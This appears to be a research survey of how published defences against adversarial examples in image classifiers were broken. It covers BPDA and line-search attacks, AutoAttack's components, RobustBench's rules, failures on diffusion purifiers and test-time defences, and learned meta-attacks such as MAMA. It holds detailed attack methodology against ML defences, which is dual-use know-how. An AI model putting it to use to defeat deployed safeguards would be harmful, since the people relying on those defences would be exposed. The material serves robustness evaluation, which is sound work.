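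The developers attacked the defence with a loss made of four parts: one to fool the classifier, one to pass the noise check, and two to pass the step check. The last two could not be differentiated directly, so the developers used BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could satisfy all four parts at once. Because only one part had a weight, they expected the other three to have almost no effect.

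They also noticed that, at a budget of 0.1, the paper reported a PGD success rate of 8.5% with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with the margin loss. The two usually differ by a few percentage points at most. They traced the gap to the code, where the developers had written their own PGD without the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. When a model is confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be 0.00001 or smaller, and the image hardly moves. The defence's step check used the same code, so it also measured distance from the boundary badly. The developers said they had left out the sign on purpose.

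Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to make an adversarial example $x'$ with high confidence, which passes the noise check but is too far from the boundary to pass the step check. They then looked for a better image on the straight line between $x'$ and the original $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

Every image on this line is within the budget, because none is further from the original than $x'$. There is often an image between the boundary and $x'$ that passes both checks.

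At first they tried 1,000 points on the line. This took several minutes per example because the defence runs its own attack on every image it checks. Sometimes the points were also too far apart to include one that worked. They then switched to a binary search. If the midpoint passed the noise check but was too far from the boundary, they moved towards the boundary, and if it was too close, they moved away. If it failed both checks, they made a new $x'$ and started again. The binary search cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the defence detected none of the adversarial examples.

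PGD and binary search are standard tools, but the idea of searching along this line came from understanding how the two checks conflict. This attack is the most specialised of the three, though it may not have been necessary. The defence resembles The Odds are Odd, and Tramèr and colleagues say they could have tried matching a natural image here too, but wanted to demonstrate a new type of attack. They left readers to find out whether matching would work. Other researchers later attacked two of these three defences automatically.

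### What the work costs

Researchers have published a few figures for how long such attacks take. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that the four researchers behind the 2020 study had spent "the last two months" breaking the thirteen defences. If all four had worked on nothing else, that would be a little under three weeks of one person's time per defence, which is probably an overestimate.

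The most precise record is of a single attack. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020) filmed himself breaking a detector based on honeypots, which are deliberately planted weaknesses that gradient attacks tend to find. The recording lasts 148 minutes and begins when he first opens the code. He measured success by AUC, a score that is 1 when the detector separates adversarial from clean images perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than guessing.

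| Time (minutes) | Progress |
|---|---|
| 0–26 | Sets up the code |
| 44 | Reproduces the developers' result with a standard attack |
| 72 | First break, with an AUC of 0.40 |
| 116 | Stronger attack, with an AUC of 0.25 |
| 142 | Final attack, with an AUC of 0.017 |

Preparing and confirming the baseline took almost a third of the time. Most people would need longer, because Carlini had already broken many defences and the developers had given him working code. A later paper, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023), again puts the typical time at "just a few hours". None of these accounts estimates the monetary cost of the human work.

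The two estimates give very different totals. In early 2020 Carlini reported that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 papers proposing defences, or 150 to 300 in all. One expert spending two and a half hours on each paper could attack them all in 9 to 19 working weeks. At the rate of the 2020 study, the same work would take one person roughly 8 to 15 years.

Carlini concluded from the recording that breaking defences is "often a purely mechanical process". This seems to conflict with the claim, which he had co-signed seven months earlier, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The recording helps to reconcile the two. Every technique he used was standard, but he chose which parameters to change and decided to split the loss according to whether the image already fooled the classifier or the detector. These choices may be routine for someone with his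 experience and still be hard to write down as a procedure.

Even an expert can start with the wrong approach. In 2023 Carlini broke AI-Guardian, a defence that combined a secret pattern with a secret reordering of the class labels. He had GPT-4 write the code, and published the whole exchange. He first tried to recover the pattern, and only later realised that he had to work out the reordering first. His first complete attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries to the model, and he then designed one that needed fewer. Carlini blames these false starts on his own ideas, and is certain that he would have been faster writing the code himself.

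Getting other people's research code to run adds to the work. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tried to run a large collection of published defences, and most did not work after a few hours of manual effort. Common reasons were outdated software libraries and missing instructions for installation or for training the model. Sometimes the developers also keep changing the defence. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes breaking one by editing a single line of code. The developers added a component that was not in their paper, and he broke that version with another one-line change. He sent six emails over six weeks before they supplied a third version, which he also broke by changing one line.

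Some attacks need a lot of computation. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All used 20,000 altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or about two million model evaluations, whereas a 40-step PGD attack needs about 40. One form of ME-Net took about a second to process each image, and adversarially training it would have taken about ten years on a single processor. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained version, and on the ordinary version they ran only the best attack they had found for another form of ME-Net. With another slow defence, they stopped the attack once the defence's accuracy was close to that of the undefended model, though they thought more repeats would lower it further.

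The result therefore depends partly on who does the work and when they stop. ME-Net's developers had tested it fairly thoroughly with several adaptive attacks, and their main white-box attack left 35% accuracy without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues added EOT and reduced this to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues also built a fairly elaborate attack on the classifier with four scores before noticing a much simpler one that succeeded every time. For Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, they judged that 37% was close to the true value because the defence was simple and more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one point, but they could not prove it.

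There is some evidence that experts working separately arrive at similar attacks. Hosseini and colleagues independently published an attack very similar to the score-matching attack on The Odds are Odd. Beginners can also break defences with an expert's help. Carlini recalls a project in which four undergraduates with no experience of adversarial attacks broke several defences under his guidance. He wrote none of the code, but they still needed an expert to tell them which papers to read and to advise them as they worked.

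Researchers have little professional reason to break defences. Carlini and colleagues note that the field typically does not regard breaking one defence as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. Carlini also points out that developers who break their own defence after spending six months building it have nothing to publish. By 2024 he had broken over 30 published defences and thought that hundreds of other people, if not thousands, could do the same, but few did. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to breaking a defence accepted at one of the four top security conferences.

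## One fixed attack for every defence

Few researchers break defences by hand, so many published defences never face an outside attack. A standard attack that anyone could download and run would give each of them at least one serious check. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen built AutoAttack for this purpose. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they observed that even developers who tried to follow published advice on testing had produced misleading results, and they blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that needed no tuning for each new defence.

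AutoAttack takes little time to run compared with the time an expert would spend designing an attack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran it on four robust models using one graphics processor, which took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours per model. When they repeated the test with different random seeds, robust accuracy varied by only about 0.02 percentage points. The settings are the same for every model, so developers can't accidentally weaken the test, for instance by choosing a bad step size.

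Relying on volunteers to attack defences has also worked poorly. An earlier website, RobustML, collected developers' claims and invited outsiders to refute them, but Croce and colleagues report that too few outsiders did so for the site to show the state of the field.

### The four attacks

Two of AutoAttack's four components are versions of PGD that set their own step size. Croce and Hein call the method Auto-PGD, or APGD. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and they found that the best value varied a great deal from model to model. APGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed range of a pixel, and shortens it when progress slows. It also adds some momentum, so that each update keeps a quarter of the previous movement:

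$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta_t\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the current step size and $\Pi$ the same projection as in PGD.

APGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time at first and adjusts more often later. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since. After halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

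For example, a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale gives a first step size of 16. If only 15 of the first 22 updates (68%) raise the loss, the attack returns to its best image and continues with a step size of 8. If 17 do, it keeps the step size at 16.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The exceptions were mainly models on which a very large fixed step worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences make gradients uninformative, so that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of random search.

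The two APGD runs use different losses, because the cross-entropy can fail on a very confident model. Let $z_i$ be the model's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it derives from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. Suppose the scores for three classes are 9, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change the model's decision, but the second class now has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stops moving.

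Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR (logits are the model's raw scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. In the example it is $-2/5$ before the change and $-200/500$ after it, which are both $-0.4$. Adding a constant to every score makes no difference either, because the loss uses only differences. The loss is positive only when the model errs.

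AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

Here $z_{(4)}$ is the fourth-highest score. AutoAttack runs this attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On one CIFAR-10 model with very large scores, APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, but the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%.

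The third component, FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as straight, moves the input towards it, and repeats. FAB still uses gradients, but Croce and Hein report that it can work on models where gradient masking makes other attacks fail.

The last component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model's scores closer to a misclassification, using at most 5,000 queries.

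AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, applying each one only to images on which all the earlier attacks failed. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

### The original test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without randomness, most from papers at recent leading conferences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation.

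The results for the separate components show why the ensemble needs all four. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
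| Nearest fixed point, without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the two adversarially trained models, the gradient attacks give nearly the same results and Square Attack is weaker, as expected, because it uses less information about the model. On the other two models, some attacks fail almost completely and others succeed.

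Croce and Hein also tested nine models with random components, and all nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. They changed the procedure for these models by averaging the gradient over 20 random draws, leaving out FAB, and having Square Attack evaluate each change by its average effect. AutoAttack therefore has a second version for random defences, and the evaluator has to notice that a defence is random before choosing that version.

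Four of the defences in these tests were also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand. The tested versions and budgets differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough.

| Defence | Before and after AutoAttack | Before and after the handcrafted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to disagree (two versions under AutoAttack) | 34.0% → 1.02% and 30.4% → 0.00% | 48% → 0% |
| Nearest fixed point | 31.4% → 0.00% | 24% → under 0.5% |
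| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 40.8% → 18.2% | 35% → 15% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% → 18.5% | 50.0% → 0.16% |

AutoAttack did about as well as the experts on the first three defences. Its figure for k-Winners-Take-All was far too high, but low enough that readers would have known not to believe the published one. This is a large improvement over having only the published figure for a defence that nobody is going to attack by hand.

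### Why adversarially trained models suit a fixed attack

Adversarial training changes only a network's weights. The finished model is an ordinary network, differentiable and deterministic, so an attacker has no filter to replace and no randomness to average out. Training also uses the same kind of gradient attack that AutoAttack later runs, so it favours weights that resist such attacks, though the model could in principle learn to mask its gradients instead.

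Different attacks give very similar results on these models. In the 2021 version of their paper, Croce and colleagues had collected many attacks on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, and the best two differed by 0.03 points. For the three models then at the top of their leaderboard, the lowest figure anyone had obtained was between 0.01 and 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. But those lower figures came from combining AutoAttack with another generic attack, so they show only that two fixed procedures agree. Both could still miss the same adversarial examples.

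One MNIST model in the original test provides a stronger check. Its developers had trained it so that they could prove its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images.

MNIST is also where gradients were least reliable. Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack on all nine MNIST models, including the adversarially trained ones. Tjeng and colleagues had already shown, using exact calculations, that PGD could overstate the accuracy of robust MNIST networks by almost ten percentage points at a large perturbation budget. Adversarial training makes a fixed attack's accuracy estimate more trustworthy, but does not guarantee that it is close to the true value.

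### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the models for download. Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on each submitted model so that developers do not evaluate their own models.

The leaderboard excludes three types of classifier, because Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that worked reliably on them:

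- Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks cannot work on these without BPDA, and somebody has to choose the approximation for each defence.
- Classifiers with random components. EOT often helps but is not always enough, and the same image can receive different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
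- Classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive, and such defences usually need losses written by hand.

Croce and colleagues admit that these rules could discourage research on the excluded kinds of defence. They chose a reliable ranking over one open to all defences, and promised to relax the rules if a standard test for the excluded kinds appeared.

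The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and a separate column beside AutoAttack's figure shows the lowest accuracy from any attack. The software prints a warning when Square Attack does suspiciously well compared with the gradient attacks. k-Winners-Take-All triggered this warning even though it met all three rules. The team then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

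*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Researchers also still compare new automatic attacks with AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein wrote that AutoAttack should become "the minimal test for any new defense". They said explicitly that it was not the ultimate attack, and they never offered it as a replacement for adaptive attacks. But they were too optimistic about randomised defences. Their paper calls AutoAttack suitable for testing such defences, which RobustBench then excluded. Since then, most of the problems have come from developers who treated this minimal test as sufficient, often for defences that RobustBench would not accept.

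### Defences that adapt at test time

An ordinary classifier does the same calculation for every image, but some defences run a new optimisation for each image, either to clean it or to adjust the network's internal values. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine such defences. The team included Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 (2/255 in the second row).

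| What the defence does at test time | Reported accuracy | New attack | Same classifier without the defence | Cost of classifying an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the values inside each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Attacks its own prediction | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in its own prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
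| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Makes the image look clean to a jointly trained discriminator | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes the image look clean to a separate discriminator | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure that natural images share | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

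For the second defence, the developers claimed about 50%, but Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they repeated the original test. Five of the nine defences started from a classifier that was already robust. Four of these defences weakened the classifier, and the fifth did not improve it.

Several developers had misused AutoAttack by running it on the underlying classifier and then testing the complete defence on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original photograph when it fails to find an adversarial example or when the classifier is already wrong. The underlying classifiers were robust, so AutoAttack failed on most images and the developers were mostly testing their defences on unaltered photographs.

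Images transferred from AutoAttack left the first defence in the table with 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on the same underlying classifier and kept the images with the highest loss, even if they had not fooled that classifier. This cut the complete defence's accuracy to 52.2%. The eighth defence had a reported accuracy of 67.79% under AutoAttack but 63.83% under the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which should have made its developers suspicious.

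In other cases the attackers had to study the defence. The fifth defence cleans an image in several steps. The usual form of BPDA would ignore the cleaning and use the gradient at the final image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed each of them towards an error, and accuracy fell to 3.7%. The original evaluation of the last defence used BPDA, although every part of the system was differentiable. Croce and colleagues computed the real gradient, averaged it over 200 random draws, and more than halved the reported accuracy.

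The fourth defence exposes a gap in AutoAttack. It alters each image to make the model more confident in the class it already predicts. This almost never changes the prediction, so it cannot make the model more robust. But the model then reports high confidence almost everywhere, which hides useful differences in its scores. All four components of AutoAttack rely on those differences, because Square Attack uses the scores and the others use their gradients. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, and measured 66.6% with and without the defence. RayS is also a generic attack, so a larger fixed ensemble could have caught this failure.

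The most effective attack differed from case to case, and Croce and colleagues could not offer a standard procedure for defences of this kind. They used only known techniques, but the hard part was finding the right combination for each defence.

### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model is a generative network that turns noise into an image through many small denoising steps. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls DiffPure the canonical defence based on such models. DiffPure adds random noise to an incoming image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which should also remove the attacker's changes. A normal classifier then labels the cleaned image.

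Computing the exact gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so researchers first used approximations. The choice of approximation greatly affected the measured accuracy. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with PGD and EOT at a budget of 8/255. DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when they estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards, but 46.8% when they computed it through a shortened version of the denoising chain.

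Lee and Kim also found that PGD with EOT generally beat AutoAttack on these defences, and that its advantage grew as the defence added more noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces much of the difference to how AutoAttack's code for random defences selects its results. The code accepted an altered image as adversarial if the defence misclassified it once. If the defence gets an altered image wrong on one run in ten, AutoAttack may encounter that run, record a success and stop altering the image. The defence will probably get the image right when the tester measures accuracy. The researchers changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one that the defence misclassified most often. AutoAttack then gave about the same results as PGD with EOT.

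Later attacks compute the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purification defence, uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate values and recalculates the rest when needed. DiffAttack computes the gradient one segment at a time, which saves memory but takes longer, as *VideoPure* (2025) points out. The computation is still very slow. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a weak purifier with just nine denoising steps could process only 16 images a day on one high-end A100 processor. At that rate, a test on 1,000 images would take about two months.

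Developers know about these problems but still want figures they can compare. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies which found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, and one which found PGD with EOT more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare its defence with adversarial training. Full gradients remove one source of error, but a tester must also make sure the code evaluates each candidate more than once.

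DiffBreak, a 2025 attack designed specifically for purifiers, makes smooth, low-frequency changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy. The changes are not limited to the usual pixel budget, so this result does not refute a claim of robustness at 8/255. TARO's own defence kept 90.1% accuracy, but that figure comes from its developers, who used an attack that other researchers had designed for earlier purifiers.

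### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained models without any adversarial training. The defence gives a classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added. It also attaches a small classifier to each of several layers of the network and combines their answers. The combination rule, CrossMax, first shifts each layer's scores so that its highest-scoring class has a score of zero. It then shifts each class's scores so that its highest score across the layers is zero, and finally takes the third-highest score for each class. This stops one very confident layer from deciding the result.

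The defence did well under AutoAttack. When an attacker could change an image by any amount to make the model assign it to a particular class, the result also looked like that class to a person. Researchers associate this property with robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from the released code and attacked it in stages. The table starts with PGD, and each later row adds something to the attack in the row above. The perturbation budget is 8/255. The figures come from 100 images, so they are uncertain by a few points.

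| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, then transfer the images | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Add EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Add more steps, more random draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining these images with those from a second tailored attack brought the final figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while making the adversarial images. CrossMax had masked the gradients, probably because each class's final score depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the image can alter which ones count. The idea is simple, but someone first had to identify CrossMax as the problem.

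The first published version of this break contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so each stage got a fresh budget. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the limit, and argued that the defence kept some robustness when the attack stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and published the figures above. They now save the adversarial images and check them with a separate program.

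This is a fair argument for standard attacks, because code written for one defence gets less scrutiny than code that hundreds of people use. But wide use did not prevent the error in AutoAttack's handling of randomised defences.

Croce and Hein joined the corrected study, which states that running a standard tool such as AutoAttack "is not sufficient". This is blunter than what they wrote in 2020, but consistent with it.

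### What the failures have in common

Almost all of these defences break at least one of RobustBench's rules. The nine test-time defences run an iterative calculation on each image, diffusion purifiers combine iteration with randomness, and Ensemble everything everywhere is random and masks its gradients. RobustBench had published its rules before most of these tests, so a developer could have known that an AutoAttack score for such a defence would be unreliable. However, k-Winners-Take-All satisfied the rules and still scored far too high, so the rules do not catch every unreliable score.

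Some of these failures took more knowledge of the defence to correct than others. Some corrections would suit a fixed procedure. For example, AutoAttack could return its highest-loss image when it fails, evaluate each candidate several times on a randomised defence, and include an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Even a 500-step PGD attack that was not tailored to the defence in Ensemble everything everywhere beat AutoAttack by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100.

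Other corrections depended on how the defence worked. Someone had to decide to replace CrossMax with an average, or to use the gradients at every stage of a cleaning process. A fixed attack cannot include every such change, because developers can always add a component that the attack's designers never considered. A program could try removing or replacing components one at a time and keep the changes that lowered accuracy, but it would then be choosing a different attack for each defence.

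## An attack learned on some defences and used on others

Croce and Hein wrote AutoAttack's rules by hand, including the one for when APGD halves its step size. A program could instead learn such rules by attacking many models and keeping whatever works. An attack learned this way is called a meta-attack. For Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA), Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network to steer an attack on several defences, then ran it on other defences without retraining. After training, MAMA is as fixed as AutoAttack, but it may suit a new defence better because it was trained on several others.

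### Learning the update rule

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, discarding its size, and keeps no record of earlier steps. For example, if the step size is 2 and the gradient at one pixel is positive, then negative, then positive again, PGD moves the pixel up by 2, down by 2 and up by 2, jumping over the best value each time. An attack that tracked these reversals could take smaller steps and settle between the two positions.

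Xiong and Hsieh (2020) had already built an attack with such a memory in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*. They wanted stronger attacks for adversarial training, and first checked whether PGD could be improved. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, searching for the step size at every step cut accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09%. The search was too slow to use throughout training, so they trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to choose the steps.

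For each pixel value, the network takes the current gradient $g_t$ and its state $h_t$, and computes the change $\delta_t$ and the next state:

$$\delta_t = \tanh(V h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t).$$

The attack adds $\delta_t$ to the pixel and projects the image back into the allowed region, as PGD does. The matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$ are the learned part, and they contain only 120 numbers because every pixel shares them and differs only in its state. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the size of the image.

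Xiong and Hsieh trained the attack by running it for ten steps and adjusting the matrices to raise the loss at every step, with more weight on later steps. Because every step counts, this training favours an attack that raises the loss early over one that reaches the same loss only at the end.

They trained the network alongside one classifier but also used it against classifiers trained in other ways. The table gives robust accuracy for two CIFAR-10 models with the same design. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and altered images.

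| Attack | Steps | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 42.32% | 48.83% |
| PGD | 100 | 40.75% | 48.30% |
| Learned | 10 | 41.07% | 48.38% |
| Learned | 40 | 40.70% | 48.27% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 42.26% | 45.94% |

The learned attack did in 40 steps what PGD did in 100, but it ended up lowering the models' accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points more. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, beat the learned attack by more than two points on the TRADES model but did worse than it on the other model. Learning how to maximise a loss doesn't help much if another loss would suit the model better.

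### How MAMA trains for unseen defences

Xiong and Hsieh trained their network and classifier together, so that each kept adjusting to the other. Yang and colleagues wanted an attack that would also work on finished models that played no part in its training. Their network $m_\phi$, with learned parameters $\phi$, also takes the gradient and a memory state, and returns a direction $d_t$:

$$d_t,\, h_{t+1} = m_\phi(\nabla_t, h_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t + \alpha\, d_t).$$

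Here $\nabla_t$ is the gradient of the loss at the current image, and $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ are the step size and projection from PGD. In simplified form, the training objective for a defence $f$ is

$$J_f(\phi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big[ L(f(x_{t+1}), y) - \lambda\, D\big(d_t, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_t)\big) \Big],$$

averaged over the training images. The first term rewards a high loss along the whole path. The second is a penalty, in which $D$ measures how far the network's direction is from the one PGD would take, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. With a very large $\lambda$, the network would simply learn to imitate PGD. A moderate value keeps it close to a method that already works, and lets it depart from PGD where the gain in loss is worth the penalty.

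The penalty also makes training easier. An early step affects the final loss through every later step, and Xiong and Hsieh note that gradients computed through such long chains can become unmanageably large. They avoided the problem by using only ten steps. A penalty on each direction gives the network some training signal that doesn't depend on the rest of the chain.

An attack trained this way could still become too specialised in the defences used for training. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the training defences into a meta-train group and a meta-test group, and practise carrying the attack from one to the other. In outline, they take a trial step that improves the attack on the meta-train group,

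$$\phi' = \phi + \beta\, \nabla J_{\text{train}}(\phi),$$

and then choose the real update to raise $J_{\text{train}}(\phi) + \mu\, J_{\text{test}}(\phi')$, where $\beta$ is the size of the trial step and $\mu$ a weight. The second term measures how well the attack does on the meta-test group after learning only from the meta-train group.

This is different from training on all the defences at once. For a small trial step,

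$$J_{\text{test}}(\phi') \approx J_{\text{test}}(\phi) + \beta\, \nabla J_{\text{train}}(\phi) \cdot \nabla J_{\text{test}}(\phi).$$

The last term is positive when a change that improves the attack on one group also improves it on the other, and negative when the change makes it worse on the other. Training therefore favours rules whose improvements carry over between groups. But the network can only learn to handle differences that exist among the training defences. If none of them uses randomness, for example, splitting them into groups can't prepare the network for defences that do.

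### The test on twelve CIFAR-10 defences

Yang and colleagues tested MAMA on twelve CIFAR-10 defences. They had trained it on four of these: TRADES, AWP (which also perturbs the model's weights during training), Unlabeled (which adds unlabelled images) and HYDRA (which removes many of the network's connections). MAMA gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all twelve, including the eight it had not been trained on.

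Their tables also list some much larger differences, but these compare MAMA's results with the accuracies that the defences' developers first reported. The table below separates the comparisons.

| Models | MAMA compared with | Reduction in measured robust accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet model | The developers' original figure | 10.82 |
| The same ImageNet model | AutoAttack | 0.00 |
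| Twelve CIFAR-10 models | AutoAttack | 0.03 to 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 models | The same starting-point method without the learned optimiser | 0.05 to 0.18 |

On the ImageNet model, AutoAttack and MAMA both measured 32.65%, 10.82 points below the reported 43.47%. The gap shows that the original test was weak, and AutoAttack revealed this as well as MAMA did.

The last row gives the best estimate of what the learning achieved. MAMA begins each attack with output-diversified initialisation (ODI), which draws a random weight for every class score and moves the image to increase the weighted sum. Different restarts therefore begin from images on which the model's outputs differ. ODI can help any gradient attack, learned or not. On the defence where MAMA beat AutoAttack by 0.40 points, the learned optimiser contributed at most 0.18, so at least 0.22 came from the rest of the method. On the defence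 where the lead was only 0.03 points, ODI without the learned optimiser would have done slightly worse than AutoAttack.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a lead of 0.03 to 0.40 points means 3 to 40 more adversarial examples. The smallest leads are close to AutoAttack's variation between random seeds, but all twelve differences favour MAMA, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The learned attack was slightly better, but not by enough to change a reader's judgement of any of these defences.

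MAMA also needed fewer forward passes (runs of the model on an image) than AutoAttack, about 2,000 compared with 7,400. Much of this difference probably comes from leaving out Square Attack, which alone can use up to 5,000 passes. Square Attack usually adds little on adversarially trained models, but it is a useful safeguard when gradients are misleading, as they were on k-Winners-Take-All. Counting only forward passes also overstates the difference in computation, because gradient attacks need a backward pass at each step and Square Attack needs none.

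### A new model or a new kind of defence

Yang and colleagues study only adversarially trained models, so the eight unseen defences were the same kind of model as those the attack was learned on. Their weights differed, and so did some of their training methods, but all were ordinary differentiable networks. An attacker could use the same loss and gradient computation on each of them, and only had to increase the loss more efficiently.

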